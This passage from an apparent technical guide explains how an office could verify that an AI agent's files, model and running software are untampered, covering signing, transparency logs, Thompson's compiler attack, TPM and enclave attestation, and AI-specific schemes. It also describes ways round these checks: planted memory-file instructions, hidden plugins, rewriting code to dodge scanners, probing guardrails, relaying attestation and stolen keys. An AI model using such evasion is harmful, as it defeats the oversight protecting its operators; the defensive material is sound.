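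To check the signature, the administrator needs the publisher's public key. An intruder may have replaced the copy on the suspect machine, in which case software that the intruder signed would pass. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a message to a security mailing list, complains that newer signing tools handle the old problem of getting the right key to users worse than PGP, the long-established system for signing email and software, because they have given up trying to solve it. The simplest remedy for a small firm is to save the key when it approves the assistant and keep a copy offline. If the firm has no saved key, the administrator can fetch the key from two unrelated places and check that the copies match.

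### Comparing the hashes

Suppose the publisher's release contains 371 files. The administrator compares hashes and finds that 369 of them are on the disk unchanged, one differs, and one is missing. The disk also has 42 files that are not in the release.

The file that differs holds the default settings, which the administrator edited during installation, so the administrator compares it line by line with the copy the firm saved at approval rather than the published release. The installer may have deleted the missing file, since installers often delete files they no longer need, but the file could also be a list of forbidden commands that an intruder deleted. If the installer deleted it, the file should also disappear when the administrator installs the same release on a spare machine.

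Of the 42 extra files, 36 belong to the 14 skills, and five are notes and logs that the assistant writes. The last is a small plugin in a folder that the program searches when it starts. Because the genuine program loads this plugin, it can change what the assistant does even if all 369 matching files are genuine. A tool that checks only the files on the publisher's list will miss an added file like this, so the administrator also has to look for files on the disk that are not on the list.

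### What a signature shows

A valid signature is good evidence of who released a file if the key is the right one and hasn't been stolen, but the file may still be harmful. The inspector also needs to know whose signature to expect. Many uploaders on Hugging Face offer models under the name Llama, which belongs to Meta. In the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says that security researchers uploaded malicious models under that name to show that users can't rely on it. Each uploader could sign a copy with their own key, and every signature would be valid. A tool that reports only "signature valid" is therefore of little use until the inspector has set it to accept a particular signer.

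Sigstore, a free signing service that Maruseac recommends, lets the signer log in with an existing account, so there is no long-term secret key to leak. Whoever checks the signature must state the expected account and the company that vouches for it. Anyone who takes over the account can still sign as its owner.

### Signed models and unsigned skills

A large model is spread over many files, including the weights, the settings and a tokenizer that splits text into units for the model. Someone who replaced only the tokenizer could change how the model processes its input. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format that covers all the files together. The signing tool hashes every file, writes the hashes into one list and signs the list. To verify the model, an inspector checks the signature, recomputes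 each hash and compares it with the list. A change to any listed file causes a mismatch. The signature sits in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model.

Signing matters more for models than for ordinary programs because nobody can read a model's billions of numbers and tell whether it will misbehave.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science, signs models as people upload them and verifies them on its servers. Maruseac hopes that the software that loads models will eventually refuse any whose signature fails, but in July 2026 he still described that as a possible future. An inspector therefore can't assume that a model on a disk has passed any check.

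A signature made at upload protects the model only against later changes. In the podcast, Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged a colleague's training job by altering a saved intermediate copy of the model, from which the training then restarted. If the team had signed the finished model, the signature would still have been valid. The working group wants to record a model's earlier history in the same signed file, for instance that one model is a compressed version of another. One design puts a signature on each line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line.

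Signing is further behind for skills. The signing library treats a model as a folder of files, so it could sign a skill or an instruction file with almost no changes, and the working group plans to support this. Ying, Yang and colleagues reported in March 2026, in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, that OpenClaw's marketplace had no rigorous code audit and no signature check before users installed a skill. The administrator could download the office assistant's 11 marketplace skills again and compare hashes. This would reveal a change the contractor made on the firm's machine, but not one that somebody made in the marketplace before both downloads.

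### Amazon Q: an official release with malicious code

In July 2025 an intruder got malicious code into an official release of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's AI coding assistant. Visual Studio Code is Microsoft's program for writing software. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains what happened. The extension's automatic build system held an access token for GitHub, the site that hosts the extension's public source code, and the token gave more rights than it should have. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the source, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

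Amazon distributed the code to customers, but a syntax error stopped it from running. The company revoked the token, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0.

Every check described so far would have passed on a customer's machine. The installed files matched the official release because the official release was itself altered. A customer who had approved version 1.84.0 would also have found that the installation matched its records. Someone who read the changes between that version and the previous one could have found the altered code, since it was in the public source.

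Amazon's bulletin of 23 July also gives the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0, which begins 47f7840e. A match with this hash identifies a copy that the owner should remove. Amazon asked customers to remove derivative copies as well, which could have different hashes. An inspector should therefore check the publisher's security notices on the day of the inspection and compare the files with known-bad hashes as well as known-good ones.

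### Public logs of releases

A publisher, or anyone else who controls the signing key, could also sign a special release and send it only to the office. The signature would be valid, and researchers who study the public version would never see that release.

Transparency logs make this hard to hide. A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without detection. The publisher logs the hash of every release, and users' software refuses any release that isn't in the log. The special release would then either fail to install or leave a public entry that customers, researchers and the publisher's other staff could notice.

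These logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree so that a check doesn't require downloading the whole log. In a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₈, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. Pairing again gives h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and hashing those two together gives a single value, the root, which the operator signs. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

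To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The inspector does the rest:

1. Compute h₃ from the release on the disk.
2. Hash h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. Hash h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄.
4. Hash h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈ and compare the result with the signed root.

If the result matches, the release is in the log. Forging the proof would require finding different data with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256. Eight entries need three hashes because 8 = 2³, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries needs 20. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 640 bytes. The full list of entry hashes would take 33,554,432 bytes, about 50,000 times as much.

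The proof ties a release to one particular root, and a dishonest operator might show different roots to different people. Independent parties called witnesses guard against this by checking that each new root extends the previous one and then signing it, so a user who requires their signatures can expect to see the same log as everyone else. Other parties, called monitors, read the entries and look for suspicious ones. Sigstore runs a central log called Rekor, and Josefsson doesn't consider its centralisation a major problem, because monitors and witnesses watch it.

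Log entries protect users only if someone checks them. The administrator can act as a monitor on a small scale by searching the log for the publisher's name and the approved version. If two entries for the same version have different hashes, that is a reason to ask the publisher why. A log would not have stopped Amazon Q 1.84.0, because everyone received the same copy.

### From source code to binary

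Before reading the published source code of an open-source program, the administrator should confirm that the copy on the disk was built from it. Programmers write source code, and for many languages a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor executes. An intruder who controls the build server can add code during that translation. In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, the intruders' malware swapped a source file during the build, and the company then signed the resulting program.

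A reproducible build lets outsiders check that a published binary was compiled from its stated source. The publisher states which source, compiler version and settings it used. Anyone can then repeat the build and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the published binary. If several people in different organisations get a hash that matches, an intruder on the publisher's build server can't have changed the binary without also compromising all of their machines.

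Ordinary builds rarely pass this test. Compilers may write the date and time or the source folder's name into the binary, and some process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Publishers have to remove all of these differences before an inspector can learn much from a mismatch.

Many agent programs are written in languages such as JavaScript or Python, which can run without a separate binary. Rebuilding the program from source is still a useful check, because publishers often combine hundreds of source files into one compressed file that is hard to read. This method doesn't work well for model weights. Repeating the training of a large model would cost millions of dollars and require data that developers seldom publish. Even then, small differences in the order of calculations on parallel chips would produce slightly different weights.

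A successful rebuild check shows only that the binary and the source match. Anyone who rebuilt Amazon Q 1.84.0 from its published source would have gotten the malicious code too.

### Thompson's compiler

Everyone who rebuilds a program also relies on a compiler. Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes a compiler that inserts code found in none of the source files.

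Thompson starts with a harmless case. The C compiler is written in C, so an older version compiles each new one. Suppose the programmers want \v to mean a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source once, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the installed compiler already translates \v to 11. The source no longer contains the number, but each new compiler gets it from the previous one.

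A malicious change can survive in the same way, and Thompson builds one in stages. He first alters the compiler so that it recognises the source of the Unix login program and adds a second password, known to him, that opens any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon spot this. He then adds another alteration that recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both alterations into the output. He compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes both alterations from the source. Whenever anyone uses the installed compiler to build a new compiler from the clean source, the new compiler still contains both alterations and adds the secret password to every login program it builds.

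Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." According to Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, he carried out the attack he described, and the victim never noticed, even after examining the binaries, because the compiler had also altered the tool for examining them.

Reproducible builds do not defend against a subverted compiler. If ten people use the same subverted compiler to rebuild a login program, they all get the same binary with the same secret password, and their agreement is falsely reassuring.

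### Wheeler's reply

For two decades many security specialists assumed there was no answer. David A. Wheeler offered one in a 2005 paper and proved it formally in his doctoral dissertation, which he presented as Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. His method tests whether a compiler binary matches its source, using a second compiler of different origin. Call the suspect compiler A, its source s, and the second compiler T. The tester then proceeds as follows:

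1. Compile s with A and check that the output is identical to A. This establishes that A can reproduce itself.
2. Compile s with T. The output, stage 1, is a working compiler.
3. Compile s with stage 1. The output is stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

Step 1 can't expose Thompson's attack, because his compiler reproduces itself perfectly. Step 2 doesn't use A, so stage 1 can't inherit planted code from it. Stage 1 and A contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But if A was compiled faithfully from s, both carry out the instructions in s, so both should produce the same output when given the same input. Step 3 gives stage 1 the input that A received in step 1, so its output, stage 2, should be identical to A. If A contains planted code that isn't in s, stage 2 will lack that code and won't match A.

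The last step only checks whether two binaries are identical, which takes seconds. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because working out whether two different binaries do the same thing is extremely hard, and no general procedure can do it in every case.

Wheeler's method assumes that T compiles s correctly and doesn't contain the same planted code as A. T may have other faults, even malicious ones, as long as they don't affect this test. Compiler A must always give the same output for the same input, and the tester needs the exact source and settings that produced A. The computer running the test could also falsify the comparison, so a careful tester repeats the test on different hardware and with other choices of T. An attacker would then have to subvert every one of these tests as well as A to escape detection.

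Wheeler demonstrated the method on three compilers, including GCC, a widely used free compiler for C. A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source, but someone must still read the source. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because a compiler that writes the time into its output would also fail to match.

The office administrator will not do any of this. The agent program runs on layers of compiled software that other people built, and the administrator's firm has to count their compilers as part of the trusted base, the parts that inspectors trust because they can't check them. Wheeler's test helps the firm indirectly, because one careful group can run it on a compiler and publish the result for everyone who uses the same binary.

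### Reading the code

After these checks, the administrator still has to read the extra plugin, the changed settings file, and the skills whose published versions nobody at the firm has reviewed. When the firm approves an update, it should also read the differences between the old and new versions, which could have caught the Amazon Q code. Skills need a slower reading than scripts because a plain English sentence can be harmful. The inspector should also search the text for invisible characters, which a model can process but a person can't see on the screen.

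Scanners can search a whole program for risky patterns. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Agents* that their scanner, Agent Audit, raised 617 findings in the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept any text from the model without checking it, so an attacker who influences the model can influence the commands those tools run.

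Those numbers don't mean 617 security holes, since the scanner placed only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier. A separate scan of OpenClaw produced 680 raw findings, and the tool's automatic triage classed 615 of them, or 90.4 per cent, as likely false positives. Most of those concerned the wide powers that OpenClaw's developers deliberately grant its extensions. Of the remaining 65, most of which concerned passwords and other credentials, the triage marked 31 as confirmed and left 34 for a person to review. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all the evidence comes from their own tools and that independent replication would strengthen it.

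An inspector looking for tampering has particular reason to be careful with the 615. The triage dismissed most of them because powerful extensions are normal in OpenClaw, but a planted extension would look powerful in the same way. The scanner looks for weaknesses regardless of who wrote the code, and it can't detect changes because it has no reference copy. The administrator can supply one by scanning the approved release and the installed copy with the same version of the tool. If the approved release gives 680 findings and the installed copy gives 681, the administrator should read the extra one first, even if the triage dismissed it. Equal counts prove little, since an intruder can run the same public scanner and rewrite the planted code until the scanner no longer flags it.

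Two findings in the OpenClaw scan concerned skills. One skill included an instruction to edit the assistant's long-term memory file, where a planted instruction could last into later sessions. The other, from a community contributor, contained a command that downloads a script from the internet and runs it immediately. An inspector could find that this second skill matches its published version exactly, and read every line of it, without seeing the code that will run. That code is on someone else's server, and the server's owner can change it after the inspection without altering any file on the firm's disk.

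## Proving which program is running now

Even if the office administrator has accounted for every file on the assistant's disk, the program that answers tomorrow's email may differ from the one stored there. A running program sits in memory, where an intruder with enough rights can alter it without changing its file. An intruder can also start an altered copy and then restore the original file before anyone reads the disk.

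The timed checksum schemes described earlier are meant to prove which program is running with software alone, but an assistant's computer doesn't meet their conditions. Most current methods use hardware instead. A chip records each piece of software as it loads and signs the record with a secret key that software on the machine can't read. A remote inspector can then check the record without trusting the machine's operating system.

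### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. The firmware, which is software built into the machine, runs first and loads a boot loader, and the boot loader loads the kernel. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. It sends the hash, called a measurement, to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. The TPM keeps measurements in registers that software can't write to directly. Software can only ask the TPM to update a register by this rule:

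new value = hash(old value followed by measurement)

The registers return to their starting values only when the machine restarts. With SHA-256, the old value, the measurement and the result are each 32 bytes, so one register can cover a chain of any length.

This simplified example uses a rule you can work out by hand instead of SHA-256: multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement, and keep the last two digits. In the altered chain below, somebody has changed the boot loader, so its measurement is 46 instead of 45.

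| Step | Measurement (approved) | Register | Measurement (altered) | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 0 |
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| Kernel | 83 | 86 | 83 | 93 |

The kernel is identical in both chains, but the final values differ because the last step started from a different number. The order also affects the final value, so the same three approved measurements would give 72 if the boot loader came before the firmware.

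Once the altered boot loader is running, it can send the TPM a false measurement for the kernel. Under the toy rule, it would only need to send 76, because 7 × 30 + 76 = 286, which ends in the approved value, 86. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a false measurement that would produce the approved value. The boot loader also can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware sent it to the TPM before the boot loader ran.

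An inspector can tell from the final value that something in the chain changed, but not what. The machine also keeps an ordinary log of the measurements. The inspector repeats the calculation from the log, and if the result equals the register's value, the log matches what the TPM received. The inspector can compare it line by line with the approved list. Legitimate updates also change the final value, so somebody has to record new reference values after each one.

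On the office computer, the chain normally ends with the operating system. The agent program starts later, as an ordinary application that the boot process doesn't measure. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can continue the chain by hashing programs and libraries before they run. An interpreter reads Python and JavaScript scripts as data, so the administrator would have to configure this component to measure the agent program's scripts and prompt files too. The daily memory file would still have no reference value.

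### Challenge, evidence and verdict

An altered operating system can falsify the register values on its own screen. Remote attestation gets them to another computer in a form that the operating system can't change:

1. The inspector's computer sends the assistant's machine a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the chip.
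3. The inspector's computer checks the signature, confirms that a recognised manufacturer vouches for the chip's key, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. A reply recorded last month would contain the wrong nonce.
4. It compares the register values with the reference values and gives a verdict.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has an architecture for this called RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures). In RATS, the attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values and with the chip maker's statements about its chips and keys. The relying party receives the verdict and acts on it. At the office, the assistant's computer would be the attester and the administrator's clean computer the verifier. The mail server could be the relying party and refuse to open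 the shared mailbox without a good verdict from the last few minutes.

An assistant's signed log of its own actions does not prove which program is running. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that the software under suspicion writes every field of such a log. Sokolov proposes having the TPM sign a hash of the logged action along with the nonce, which ties the action to the state of the machine.

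Sokolov tried this on an emulated TPM, with one register holding a stand-in for the model's hash. The approved state and a fresh nonce produced the verdict "Attested". A different model value gave "Contested", and reusing an old reply for a new nonce gave "Expired". When Sokolov attached a forged action to a genuine reply, the verifier rejected it. The protocol worked as designed in these tests. However, they used an invented action log and no real security chip or model, so they can't show how well the protocol would resist an attack.

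### Trusted execution environments

A TPM's record covers the whole machine. On a rented server, that includes the provider's software, which customers usually can't read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) covers only a protected area that the processor sets aside. The processor measures what it loads there, signs the measurement, and stops all other software, including the host's operating system and hypervisor, from reading or changing the contents. Some TEEs, known as enclaves, hold a single program and what it needs to run. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have a similar mode for the models they run.

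A hypervisor can't read a TEE's memory, so an inspector on the host can no longer look there for the finished system prompt or compare the view from inside the TEE with the view from outside. The inspector has to rely on attestation instead.

### Proof-of-Guardrail: OpenClaw in an Amazon enclave

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tried remote attestation on OpenClaw. They considered a user who chats with an assistant run by a developer the user doesn't know, such as a Telegram bot. The developer says that a guardrail, a program that screens messages for unsafe content or false statements, checks every answer. The user can't check this claim, and the developer doesn't want to publish the assistant's prompt.

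In their design, the developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, which is also open source and handles everything that enters and leaves the assistant. Then:

1. An enclave on Amazon Web Services (AWS) loads the wrapper and records its measurement, m.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private assistant, which the enclave does not measure.
3. When a user's message x produces a response r, the wrapper computes d = hash(x, r).
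4. AWS's platform signs a document containing m and d, and the user receives it with the response.
5. The user works out the expected m from the public source code, compares it with the one in the document, recomputes d, and checks AWS's signature.

The wrapper's code is public, so the user knows that it computes d only after the guardrail has run.

Jin and colleagues then tampered with the system by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's check caught every change. These results confirm that the implementation is correct, but they provide little evidence of how well it would withstand a determined developer, who would know that hashes and signatures catch such changes and would try something else.

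Running inside the enclave slowed the assistant down, as these average times show.

| Task | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening a message for unsafe content | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing a response to a chat message | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Checking the facts in a response | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing a response to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

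Jin and colleagues report an average added delay of 34 per cent, which matches the mean of the two chat rows, while all four rows average 30 per cent. Producing the signed document took about 98 milliseconds and checking it about 5. The price difference was larger. The machine with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw, or about $140 a month instead of $8. Jin and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the memory the enclave needs to hold the guardrail's entire runtime, including a Linux kernel.

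Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the result as proof of safety. The guardrails make mistakes. In the researchers' tests, the content filter caught 54 per cent of unsafe messages, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false. A malicious developer can also test harmful wording against the open-source guardrail until some gets through. If the wrapper has a security hole, the private assistant could run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. To reduce that risk, the researchers suggest limiting the part loaded later to text, such as prompts.

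The proof also can't establish that the assistant is unmodified, because it deliberately leaves the assistant out. The developer could rewrite the system prompt every day, and users would still receive valid proofs. The model was outside the enclave too. In the experiment, the wrapper called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the network and used another outside service to screen content. The wrapper's public code determines which services it contacts, but the measurement doesn't cover what those services run.

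### Measuring the model, prompt and tools

Omega, a research system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), measures much of what Proof-of-Guardrail leaves out. It runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine on AMD processors, with the model on an Nvidia H100 chip in protected mode. Omega treats the agent's program, the model, the prompts, the tools and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) as untrusted until it has measured them, then combines their hashes into a single identity for the agent. A user sends a nonce and gets back a signed report. If somebody has swapped an adapter, the identity won't match, even if the model and the program are correct.

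Measuring all of this for every action would be slow, and starting a separate protected machine for each agent takes about 18 seconds. Omega therefore measures the hardware and its own runtime in advance and reuses the result, so each later report needs new measurements only for the parts that can change. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation. Omega's supervising software, which has more privileges than the agents, checks their tool calls against a policy and records them in a tamper-evident log. Microsoft has so far promised this sort of log for Windows only as a principle.

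Omega does not protect a component that an attacker takes over after validation. Bodea and colleagues assume that a validated component keeps behaving according to its measurement. They also exclude physical attacks and side channels, such as timing leaks. A tool on another company's server stays outside the protected area, so the attestation report can't show what that server will do later.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) considers a company that receives requests from another company's agents. The sender's organisation writes the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the system prompt into a signed identity token. Each request carries a report of what the agent is running now, and the receiver compares that report with the token. Nguyen and Husain tested ATI in a simulation with five models. They ran five variations of each attack three times on each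 model, for 75 trials per attack.

| What the attacker changed | Stopped without the configuration check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0% | 100% |
| A tool | 81% | 100% |
| The system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The 27 per cent came from models that refused to follow the altered prompt. Without the check, nothing stopped the model swap, because the agent's key and certificate stayed the same.

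These perfect scores depend on an accurate report. ATI doesn't measure the agent's binary, its container (the package of software it runs in) or the host machine, and in the simulation the comparison runs in the same process as the agent. On a real machine, an intruder who controlled the host could send the approved values while running something else. ATI also identifies tools by their module and function names, so an altered tool that kept both names would presumably pass. The check runs once, when a request enters the group of companies, and ATI does not check the other agents that the request reaches later. ATI's enforcement adds about 174 microseconds to a request in total, excluding any hardware signature, which took Jin and colleagues 98 milliseconds.

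An inspector who deals with several suppliers would benefit from a common format for such reports. The IETF published a general one in 2025, the Entity Attestation Token. Messous (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes extra fields for agents, including a hash of the model, the agent's capabilities and the outside services it may call. Tokens can be nested, so a platform's token can contain one for each agent, and each agent's token can contain one for each model. The proposal is an individual's draft from February 2026, and IETF drafts lapse after six months unless a new version replaces them. The draft recommends computing the model hash from the stored file, not from the copy in memory. For a model that a company serves over the network, it recommends an identifier that the verifier checks against the provider's own statement, so a supplier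 that swapped the model but kept the identifier would pass the check.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation in a consumer service since 2024. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the set of servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a device decides which servers may receive a request:

1. Apple adds the measurements of every software release to a public transparency log.
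2. When a server starts, its Secure Enclave, a security component in Apple's chips, loads a list of the programs that may run there. Apple has signed the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running.
3. The user's device receives the attested measurements of several servers, along with their public keys.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can read it.

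A server running an unlisted release receives nothing it can decrypt. The device is both verifier and relying party, and it checks the server before every request, whether or not the user suspects anything.

Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if a relevant update comes out first. A release may therefore run for some weeks before outsiders can examine it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools with which researchers can check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple gives them all the compiled programs but only some of the source code. Attested software can still have faults. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a flaw in Private Cloud Compute's own code that earned its finder $150,000.

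Apple also tries to protect the hardware. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server, and several teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Ernst & Young examined Apple's (2026) claims about its controls over this process for the year to 30 April 2026.

In June 2026, Apple began to extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia chips, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that these servers will handle its most demanding tasks, including those in which a model uses tools. Apple keeps an append-only record of the Google machines in the system. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so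 an attacker who compromised only one of them could not forge it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

Users still have to trust Apple, because it writes the software on both the servers and the devices that check them. However, the log would expose a special release made for a few targets.

PCC's servers keep no user data after replying to a request, and they block new code. An OpenClaw-style assistant can't follow the same rules, because it is useful largely for keeping notes and installing new skills. Its operator could run the model under PCC's rules, but the assistant's own files would need other checks.

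### What attestation costs a model supplier

The office assistant's model runs on a supplier's servers, and a few suppliers now offer customers this kind of evidence. *Remote Attestation*, by the AI company Cohere, describes the company's service, Model Vault Encrypted. A small program on the customer's computer obtains evidence about the server's main processor and graphics chip before it sends any data. If the measurements don't match an approved list, the program doesn't connect.

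Who checks the processor's evidence depends on the hardware. For AMD machines, the customer's program sends a nonce and checks the evidence itself. In the IETF's architecture, this is the background-check model. For Intel machines, a service that Intel operates checks the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the customer's program then verifies. This is the passport model.

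In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues measured how much a TEE slows a model down. They served Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on one Nvidia H100, with and without the TEE.

| Requests at once | Measure | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait for the first token | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9% |
| 1 | Tokens per second | 117 | 99 | −15% |
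| 64 | Wait for the first token | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16% |
| 64 | Tokens per second | 971 | 943 | −3% |

Suppliers charge by the token and serve many customers at once, so Cai and colleagues think the last row matters most to suppliers. A loss of 3 per cent looks acceptable. The test doesn't show how large the loss would be for the largest models, which run across many chips that have to exchange data securely.

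According to Cai and colleagues, the main barrier is that suppliers have to choose to offer attestation. Customers also need reference values for the weights and the software that runs them. For an open-weight model like the office's, the public files can supply the reference for the weights if the supplier runs those exact files and not a compressed version. If the supplier offers no attestation, customers have to fall back on statistical tests of the model's answers.

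### Software that changes after loading

A measurement describes software at the moment it loads. If an intruder later exploits a flaw to change the program in memory, the register will still hold the approved value. A fresh nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurement it covers may be weeks old. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE, reports that most attestation today checks the machine only once, usually when it starts.

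The framework divides the evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the chip and its firmware, the image layer covers the programs the operator meant to load, and the runtime layer covers what happens afterwards. Every 60 seconds by default, software inside the protected area hashes important kernel tables, lists the loaded kernel modules, and compares new programs and network connections with what the operator expects. If a check at any layer fails, the framework withdraws trust from the whole machine.

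This helps, but some attacks still escape detection. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that some ways of redirecting the kernel leave those tables unchanged, and that an intruder who stays within expected behaviour won't trigger an alarm. An assistant makes this second problem worse, because its normal behaviour includes running commands and contacting many servers. An intruder could plant an instruction in the memory file for the genuine agent program to carry out, and every measurement of the software would still be correct.

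Apple takes a stricter approach and prevents PCC servers from loading any new code. Operators who can't do this can restart the assistant's machine from approved files every night. That removes changes that exist only in RAM, but not a line planted in a memory file, which the assistant loads again in the morning.

### Code that a verifier cannot judge

Attestation identifies a program, but somebody still has to decide whether that program is acceptable. If the supplier keeps its code private, the customer can compare the measurement only with a hash that the supplier provides. A match then shows that the server runs the program the supplier says it runs, and that the program hasn't changed since the last check, but not what the code does. A computer that had installed Amazon Q 1.84.0, an official release that contained malicious code, could have passed attestation.

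Cohere's approach is to publish the source code of its protected system and make the build reproducible. Jin and colleagues let the assistant stay private but put a public guardrail around it. An inspector should find out which parts are public before relying on a green tick, because the private parts may determine how the assistant behaves.

Many companies also give their running software short-lived certificates, which a server issues after checking a few properties of the requesting process. An assistant may present one as proof of identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls this workload identity and separates it from the identity of the model (its weights) and of the agent (its prompt, persona and tools). The certificate authenticates only the container, so the assistant would still present a valid one if someone replaced its system prompt.

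### Evidence from another machine

An altered machine can answer a challenge by passing the nonce to an unmodified machine elsewhere and returning that machine's genuine signed reply. The reply has a fresh nonce, a valid signature and correct measurements, but the measurements describe the other machine.

The remedy is to tie the evidence to the connection. The protected area creates a pair of encryption keys when it starts and keeps the secret one. The hardware includes the public key in the signed evidence, and the customer encrypts the request with that key. An altered machine in the middle can forward the request but can't read it, because the secret key is on the genuine machine. Cohere and Apple do this. The method also helps with services that spread requests over hundreds of servers, since only servers whose keys the customer has accepted can decrypt a request.

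Proof-of-Guardrail instead ties the evidence to the message and the response. Relaying does not defeat this check, because a valid document shows that the guarded program produced that response, wherever it ran. But neither the document nor its hash keeps the message secret in transit.

The administrator can't easily add this protection to a TPM on the office computer, because its mail program and browser don't tie their connections to the TPM's evidence. For a machine in the same room, it is simpler to unplug the network cable and connect the inspecting computer directly, as Seshadri and colleagues did for their timing test. Without a network, the machine can't pass the challenge to another computer.

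### Trust in the chip maker

The signature on the evidence can be trusted only if the signing key can, and the inspector has no way to examine that key. Sokolov comments that hardware attestation changes where trust is needed but doesn't remove the need for it. Whom the inspector has to trust depends on the design. Spina and colleagues distinguish evidence that rests on the chip maker's certificates alone, evidence that a cloud provider has partly checked on the customer's behalf, and evidence that passes through a service run by the chip maker. One system can combine these, as Cohere's AMD machines do by relying on AMD's certificates for the processor and an Nvidia service for the graphics chip. Jin and colleagues' users have to trust AWS, whose hypervisor does the measuring.

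In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical access to a server can break this trust. Their attack, TEE.fail, worked against the protected virtual machines of both Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the attack could extract attestation keys, which sign the evidence. Nvidia's attestation for graphics chips depends on those virtual machines, so the researchers could defeat it too and run AI workloads without any protection. A remote verifier would have no obvious way to notice, because a signature made with a stolen key is still valid.

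Intel and AMD published advisories and replied that they did not design these products to resist attacks that need physical access. That limit is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers or another tenant on the same cloud server. It is much less reassuring for a customer who suspects the supplier, because a supplier with its own data centre has physical access to every machine in it.

The office firm should therefore ask its model supplier where the attested servers are and who can open them. If the supplier rents them from a large cloud company, the supplier's staff probably can't touch the hardware and would need the cloud company's help to forge the evidence. If the servers are in the supplier's own building, a valid signature is weaker evidence that the supplier hasn't tampered with them.

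## Testing which model is answering

If the office firm's model supplier doesn't offer attestation, the administrator has only the text that the supplier's servers return, and has to work out from that whether the advertised model wrote it.

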